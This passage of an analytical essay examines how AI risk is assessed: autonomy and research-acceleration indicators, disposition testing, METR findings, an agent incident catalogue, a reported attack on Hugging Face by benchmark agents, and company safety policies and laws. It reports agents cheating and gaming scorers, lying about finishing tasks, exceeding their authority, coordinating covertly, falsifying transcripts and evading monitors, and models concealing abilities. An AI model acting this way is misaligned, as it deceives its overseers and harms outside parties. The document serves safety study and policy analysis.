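| An expert uses a specialised design model | Proposes designs | Select, make and test them | No |
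| A campaign uses persuasive chatbots | Holds conversations | Find the audience and choose the message | Mostly no |

Even in cybersecurity, a model that fails an autonomy test could still be very useful to a criminal. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the simulated network, but a skilled hacker might have known how to get it past the step where it failed. The AI Security Institute did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker, and it acknowledged that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

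As agents improve, they will take over more of the work in the third column, so METR's protocol will cover more kinds of misuse. The reply is therefore more convincing for future models, but it doesn't address attacks that become possible while a person still has to do part of the work.

### Faster research and misuse

The last reply is that AI research automation would also make misuse more dangerous, so measuring research speed gives some warning of that danger. This is plausible. Models in 2026 corrected some of the mistakes that had misled novices a year earlier, and faster research would presumably bring such corrections sooner.

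The connection is weaker for misuse that depends on practical skill or specialised data. A model like Evo may improve mainly when biologists collect better data, so an acceleration factor measured on programming and mathematics could double with little change in the danger from such a model.

Misuse can also become more dangerous even when research is not speeding up. If models are one year of ordinary progress away from being able to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, they will gain that ability in a year even with an acceleration factor of 1, and an evaluator watching only for acceleration would see nothing unusual.

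## Why capability alone does not settle the risk

A model that can cause harm by acting on its own may never do so. Tests of autonomy and AI research measure ability, and a lack of ability is much more informative about the risk than its presence. A model that can't keep a copy of itself running on a stolen server won't do so, whatever it is disposed to do, but one with that ability might never try, or might try and be caught quickly.

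When a model acts against its instructions, the probability of harm is the product of three others:

*P*(harm) = *P*(able) × *P*(tries, if able) × *P*(succeeds, if it tries)

The last term depends on what the model has access to and whether the safeguards fail. If evaluators put the first term at 0.1%, the risk can't exceed 0.1%, even if they know nothing about the other two. Once the first term is close to 100%, the risk could have almost any value, and a higher capability score can barely raise that term. The score still matters somewhat, because a more capable model is probably harder to stop.

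Even a rare tendency to misbehave matters if a developer uses a model often enough. If a model breaks its rules in one run in 10,000, and the developer runs it a million times a day, it breaks them about 100 times a day. Safeguards that stop 99% of those violations would let through about one a day.

### When inability stops being an argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four arguments a developer can make for a model's safety. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A control argument is that the restrictions would prevent one. A trustworthiness argument is that the model behaves well even though it could do harm, and a deference argument is based on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models improve.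 *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicts that developers will begin with inability arguments and eventually need others. METR's one-hour bound was an inability argument, and the best models now far exceed it.

An inability argument rests on capability evaluations, so it can miss dangers the evaluators didn't think of. It also depends on the model's dispositions, because a model that fails on purpose can look just like one that can't pass. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) warns that models may strategically conceal their abilities. Training a model on examples of people completing the task should make concealment harder, and Clymer and colleagues, like Barnes, trust a failure more if it persists after such training.

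Autonomy also weakens a developer's argument that its model can't do much damage because it has no money or servers. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that a highly autonomous system could acquire them without the developer intending it to.

### Routes with little or no autonomy

McDermid and colleagues pointed out that the risk from an autonomous system depends on where people use it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that two identical models can carry different risks if one has more access. Both would get the same capability score. A developer can reduce the risk by restricting access without changing the model. But even a model that only writes text can influence people who act on its advice.

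Their paper, published in October 2026, analyses how AI could lead to human extinction, permanent collapse or permanent loss of human influence. It describes four routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe on the way to such an outcome. Capability, access and weak safeguards appear in all four, but the other factors differ:

| Route | Additional factors |
|---|---|
| A system acts against its developers' intentions | Autonomy, persistence, strategic competence and misaligned behaviour |
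| People misuse a system | Harmful human purposes |
| An organisation fails | Organisational weaknesses, such as unclear responsibility |
| Competitors rush to deploy | Pressure to put speed before safety |

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating the autonomous route as a "universal template". A system that follows a malicious user's instructions perfectly is not misaligned in their sense, and it may need very little autonomy to cause harm. Multiplying all the factors together would also be a mistake, because zero autonomy would then imply zero risk from misuse. The product at the start of this section does not cover misuse either, since it applies only to a model that acts against its instructions.

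The table suggests that general capability is a better warning sign than autonomy, because capability appears on every route. But a factor left out of a route can still affect it, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a criminal can do more with an autonomous agent than with a chatbot.

People might also permanently lose influence without any attack or disaster. They could hand AI systems one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until they had no realistic way to take back control. An autonomy test might show that a model was good enough to tempt people to delegate, but it wouldn't measure how much they had delegated or whether they could reverse it.

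Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that the acceleration of AI research is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Barnes called automated research approximately necessary and sufficient for really dangerous things to happen. They disagree partly because Barnes was judging what is likely, while Sienicki and Sienicki are describing what is possible. Their paper gives no probabilities and leaves its formulas unspecified, so it can't show that other routes to catastrophe deserve more attention than autonomy. It does give a reason not to use general autonomy and AI research automation as the only tests.

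### Means, motive and opportunity

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR asked what the agents could do, but also whether they would attempt harmful actions and whether those attempts would succeed despite the safeguards. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them.

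The agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at distinguishing 16 effective plans for defeating the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of four runs. Performance on long software tasks therefore overstates how well these agents could support themselves while hiding from people.

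The evidence of motive came mainly from cheating. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. An agent that needs more compute to complete its task has a reason to take some, even if it doesn't want power. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

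The tendency to lie about completing a task doesn't rise steadily with capability. In a test with an impossible programming task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor and 10% for the model before that. A forecaster who saw only the two earlier models' results might have concluded that newer models were becoming more honest.

To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR says monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, so monitors could often read the equivalent of those notes.

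METR concluded that internal AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR did not report that a rogue deployment had taken place, but it expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months. 80,000 Hours left out the word "plausibly" when it presented the finding about ability and motive, which makes the finding sound more certain than it does in METR's wording.

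### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps that clearly went against a user's intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that took part in the assessment and shared them anonymously. The catalogue leaves out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, so these agents misbehaved while working on other tasks.

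Twenty-five of the incidents involved both deception and actions the user had not allowed. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if companies had used it.

The catalogue is good evidence that such behaviour occurs, but it can't show how often it does. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only the most interesting in the catalogue. Twenty-one of the incidents come from Anthropic's published model documentation, which may only mean that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the severity of the incidents within broad categories, although seven of them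 came from its own documentation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, a far more serious incident than those in the catalogue. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running several models, on a cybersecurity benchmark. Each was supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then took part in the attack.

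The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. Many had impossible tasks, because the benchmark included some software flaws that couldn't be exploited as the tasks required. These agents looked for a general way to trick the automated scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

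Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, though at least one refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's paraphrase of an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

How common the disposition appears depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them used the message board. About 58% of those that used it joined the attack, and at the attack's height the vast majority of agents active on the board were taking part. A test of one isolated agent might have shown a low rate of misbehaviour without revealing how much the rate rose in a group.

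The attack supports one part of Barnes's case for watching autonomy, her argument that copies of a model become more dangerous when they can share what they learn. METR found that the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Models that lost track of a task after a few minutes could not have sustained this coordination for days. But a time horizon measured on one agent at a time may underestimate what hundreds can do together.

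OpenAI could not have predicted from a high autonomy score that its agents would attack another company. The record of cheating was a better clue. In June, METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July attack, and found so much cheating that the model's time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored it. The agents' goal, passing a benchmark, also limited the damage. Equally capable agents with a more destructive goal could have done much more harm.

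The attack also weakened some of the reassurance from the spring, when no agent in METR's catalogue had effectively tampered with its records. In July, roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. A company that relies on transcripts to control its agents needs to know whether that proportion is growing.

METR's account has limits. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data was missing some communication. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise.

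### Why disposition is harder to measure

Even if the cheating was the better clue, the best reason to test capability before disposition is that capability is easier to establish. One honest success shows that a model can do a task, but evaluators can't prove that it will always behave well, however many tests they run. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of similar runs. That would still allow up to 3,000 incidents in a million runs.

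Models may also behave differently in real use than in tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, explains that such tests depend on simulations realistic enough to predict behaviour in real use. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during that test, so the institute checks whether models mention being tested and whether they can distinguish tests from real work when asked.

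Small changes to a test can also change its results substantially. Sehwag and colleagues gave models a task with two tools, one allowed and one forbidden, and told them what harm the forbidden tool would do. The allowed tool always returned an error. The researchers then put increasing pressure on the model through messages about, for example, deadlines or shortages, and recorded whether it switched to the forbidden tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79% of cases under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 15.8% when the tool had an obviously harmful name and 59.3% when it had a harmless one, even though the warnings were the same. A developer could report whichever figure it preferred as the model's disposition.

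These models are old, and METR put little weight on benchmarks of this kind in its Frontier Risk Report. But Sehwag and colleagues put their models in much the same position as many of the July agents, with the legitimate route to success blocked. An artificial test can be useful if it identifies a situation that developers should avoid creating.

The same study found that general capability was largely unrelated to whether a model chose the forbidden tool. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which tests models in simulated crimes, similarly found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally good at carrying out each step but differed widely in their tendency to do excessive harm. Both often refused when the researchers questioned them afterwards, so the refusals didn't indicate which model had behaved worse. Capability scores therefore can't replace measurements of disposition, even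 though they are easier to obtain.

Better tools for measuring disposition are still at an early stage. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) says that most current measures only count how often a tendency appears, while capability tests increasingly try to measure an underlying ability that carries over to new tasks. In October 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) was still supplying researchers with basic scoring guides and test questions.

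### Why METR now studies both

METR began to broaden its work before the July attack. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists capabilities, monitoring and overall risk assessment as METR's main areas of work, and announces plans to track unintended behaviour and start on safety cases about alignment in 2026. METR also planned to assess whole companies periodically instead of one model at a time. A company-wide assessment can cover unreleased models and the quality of the company's monitoring.

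According to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, agents were too unreliable until 2026 to run a rogue deployment well, so it mattered little whether they might want to. Once they became more reliable, the argument for safety had to rest partly on their motives and on the companies' safeguards. Capability tests still help determine how strong those safeguards must be, because a monitor that catches a clumsy agent may miss one that plans well.

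After the July attack, METR also called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour. It wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. 80,000 Hours suggests that one likely cause is training that rewards a model whenever it appears to have solved a problem, even if it cheated. If that is right, fixing the broken benchmark tasks would remove one opportunity to cheat, but a more capable successor trained in the same way would probably find others.

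## How company policies and laws use the two indicators

Warnings about capability or misbehaviour are of little use unless a company has decided in advance how to respond. AI developers began publishing policies for this in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

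The table compares the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, with those in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Company | AI research threshold | Treatment of autonomy | Other domains with thresholds | Safeguards at the AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Part of a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Chemical and biological weapons, at two levels | Security research, close monitoring of AI development, alignment assessments, outside review |
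| OpenAI | Two levels, from a large boost to every researcher up to full automation or a several-fold acceleration | A subject for research, with no threshold | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | Stronger security at the lower level; safeguards during development at the higher one |
| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or fully automates a research team's work | No replication threshold; exploratory work on models that might undermine human control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Stronger security against theft; a safety case before large-scale use, including inside the company |

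All three companies have a separate threshold for AI research, alongside their thresholds for particular harms. None uses a time horizon, or any other general autonomy score, as a threshold. They have therefore adopted the weak reading of METR's argument for AI research, but they treat autonomy as either a research topic or one part of a broader danger.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI includes autonomy as one of several conditions. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Such systems meet the threshold once they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model that trains its own successor could meet it even if an identical model that only answers customers' questions did not. Anthropic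 expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where agents could interfere with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety.

Anthropic says the argument for safety at this threshold may at first be simple and rely mainly on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to need monitoring, limits on the models' access, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people. Clymer and colleagues expected other arguments to replace inability arguments in a similar order.

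### From replication to AI research

The earliest policies gave autonomy a larger role. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, which ARC Evals had tested in GPT-4. OpenAI's first framework, published that December, had a model autonomy category that covered survival outside the company's control and self-improvement. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, treated autonomy and machine-learning research as separate areas of risk.

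Over the next year and a half, all three companies made AI research the formal trigger. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous work. A model that reached it would get further tests but would not automatically need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy threshold in February 2025. Two months later, OpenAI made self-improvement its own category and moved replication and long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research. It set thresholds only for risks that met several conditions, including a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the ability involved.

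The tests had already started to move away from replication. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) describes the standard for its 2024 autonomy evaluation as tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The 2023 policy had called for tests with enough of a safety buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic admits that its methods could not confidently predict what a model six times larger could do, and that it relied instead on past observations and rough predictions.

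In March 2025 Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling (growth in computing power adjusted for better methods). In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

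Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no threshold for entry-level work. Its only AI research threshold is much higher, though Anthropic notes in the policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. The lower threshold was imprecise, but it would have given some warning before AI could replace a company's entire research staff.

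Anthropic's threshold in principle covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, because models are probably strongest there and progress is easier to assess. Its third reason for watching the field is that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly, which is the multiplication proposition.

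The first two reasons are about convenience, and neither shows that automation will become dangerous in AI research before it does in other fields. A specialised model could transform weapons design while being useless for AI research. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons would cover part of that danger, but not, for example, a breakthrough in military robotics.

Ease of measurement still matters. Whether a model can replicate on rented servers depends partly on the identity checks cloud companies use that year, so the same model could pass a replication test one year and fail it the next. A developer can observe its own research every day, but outsiders usually can't, so a company that relies on a research threshold becomes the main source of evidence about whether it has crossed that threshold.

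### Two years of progress in one

A developer reaches Anthropic's AI research threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that likely came from automating AI research.

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The company must "observe or expect" this doubling, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, so that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued. A doubling caused only by extra staff or chips would not count.

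In the policy's example of a doubling, a developer normally triples both its computing power and its algorithmic efficiency in a year, which increases effective scale ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an increase of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so AI would have to triple the rate of algorithmic progress to double the overall rate.

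The February version of the line described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could have been read as doubling researchers' productivity. After readers noted that the wording could be clearer, Anthropic specified in April that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities grow. That is a much higher bar, because researchers who produce twice as much may still have to wait for experiments.

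The choice of baseline also matters. Under the July policy, Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Suppose its models gained 7 points a year on average before AI helped much, but 9 points a year during their best stretch. A new pace of 13.3 points a year would be 1.9 times the average and about 1.5 times the best stretch. METR's estimate of 1.9 compares recent progress with the whole earlier trend, so it can't be applied directly to the policy's comparisons.

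Even with an agreed baseline, an observed doubling in the rate of progress takes months to confirm. If models gain 14 points a year instead of 7, they are 1.75 points ahead of the old trend after three months, and a single unusually good model could produce that gap. After a year the gap is 7 points, which is much harder to dismiss, but by then the company has made two years of progress at the old rate.

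Waiting for confirmation also delays the safeguards. If a company takes six months to confirm that its pace of progress has doubled and nine more to build its safeguards, by the time they are ready it will have made as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. If it had instead relied on a forecast and started building three months before the acceleration began, the safeguards would be ready six months into the acceleration, after the equivalent of only 12 months of progress at the old pace.

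This is a good reason for the policy to let an expected doubling count. But Anthropic doesn't specify how far ahead it has to look or how confident it must be. Almost any developer that believes AI will eventually automate its research expects a doubling at some point. With a five-year horizon, the threshold might already have been met in 2024, while a one-month horizon would give hardly more warning than waiting to measure the doubling.

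### Has Anthropic crossed its line?

Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that the factor was below 2. METR published its estimate of roughly 2 on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra of METR then wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed" (quoted by thezvi).

Anthropic was already moving towards the same view. On 2 November it amended the prospectus for its share sale, adding to the section on risks that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

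Eight days later, Anthropic's 10 November version of the policy indicated that the threshold should be treated as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report based on one in Gizmodo. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic based this on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Playtech adds that there is no evidence Anthropic has built a system able to improve itself autonomously, and the policy doesn't require such a system for the threshold to be reached.

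Anthropic had METR's full report before publication, and the two relied on much of the same internal data. The 2 November amendment is therefore not an independent confirmation, even though it came three days before METR published.

Observed progress alone leaves the evidence close to evenly balanced on whether the threshold was crossed. METR's central estimate of the acceleration is about 2, but METR would not be surprised by 1.3, and the policy's stricter baseline could lower the result. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he thinks the public test scores show an acceleration of only about 1.4. Rodriguez considers this a fair point about the scores, but passes on a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, that the scores were the part of METR's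 case that Anthropic did not redact, and not the main reason for its conclusion.

Cotra's reading is therefore reasonable, but outsiders cannot verify it. The policy's wording supports it, because expectations count and AI's role need only be plausible. A company selling shares also has a legal incentive to disclose serious risks early, because investors may sue if it omits one. Anthropic may have declared the crossing on weaker evidence than it would otherwise have wanted, though a premature warning is probably better than a late one.

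It matters very little whether the true factor is just above or just below 2. A danger two years away at the old pace would arrive in 12 months at a factor of 2, and less than a week later at 1.97, the factor METR derived from one of Anthropic's indicators. A threshold has to be set somewhere, and 2 is a convenient round number, but such a small difference would not justify a company postponing its safeguards.

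### What the crossing requires

Anthropic's earlier policy treated reaching a threshold as a possible reason to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The current policy adds that a pause by one careful developer could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

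Anthropic's policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at the automated research threshold, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of plans. Anthropic describes those goals as targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

The difference is clearest for theft. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even a team backed by a leading state. For itself, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security. Rodriguez wants Anthropic to do what it said it would, which by her account means having security good enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. The industry-wide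 recommendation calls for that level of security, but Anthropic could complete its planned research without reaching it.

Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical AI development activities and use AI to check them for security problems, staff misconduct and worrying behaviour by AI systems. It will test its models' dispositions, partly by examining their internal workings. It wants its own testers to become better at getting round its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty programme. Some of this work began before the crossing. The company said in April that it had launched the security projects.

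Anthropic acknowledges that at this threshold, AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be good at manipulating evidence. It therefore recommends treating much of the key evidence as possibly suspect. A company that uses AI to search its logs for AI misbehaviour needs evidence beyond that model's own reports to show that the model is reliable.

The most definite consequence of a model crossing the threshold is outside review. Any risk report that covers the model and omits important information must go to at least one external reviewer. The reviewer sees everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, and publishes a judgement on the company's reasoning and its redactions. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The public gets a second opinion but still can't see the withheld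 evidence.

The policy keeps one firm promise to delay. If Anthropic has developed a model beyond this threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Such evidence is hard to get when competitors keep their best models private, so the condition may seldom be met. Anthropic can still choose to pause when it isn't. Playtech reports that its founders told investors that safe development might require slowing capability growth, especially when AI itself is driving progress. According to Rodriguez, the company said in the November filing only that it was evaluating the implications of having crossed its threshold.

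### The treatment of autonomy in law

Laws define the same dangers by the harm they could cause, and none of the three main ones uses a time horizon or an acceleration factor as a legal threshold. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code treats autonomous operation, self-replication and the automation of AI research as abilities that could contribute to these risks. The two indicators therefore serve as evidence about a danger, much as they do in Barnes's argument.

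California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines catastrophic risk by the scale of the harm and the way a model contributes to it. The listed ways are helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user. Autonomy matters because it removes the human who would otherwise be responsible. The list doesn't include faster AI research, presumably because, as Barnes said, it harms nobody until it produces something else.

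New York's RAISE Act originally used a similar combination. The bill legislators passed in 2025 covered severe harm from weapons and from models that act with little human involvement, if the same act would be a crime when done by a person. The state later revised the law to follow California's more closely.

This difference arises partly because laws and company policies serve different purposes. A court needs to decide whether something happened or was foreseeable, and a death toll or an escaped model is easier to establish than a doubling of progress against a disputed baseline. A company deciding how much to spend on security wants warning before anything has happened, so an early and uncertain signal can still be useful to it.

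The laws cover AI research less directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to assess catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally, which is where automated research takes place. Whether a threshold like Anthropic's has legal force therefore depends on which document contains it. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, uses "catastrophic risk" there in its ordinary meaning, and addresses SB 53's definitions in a separate compliance document.
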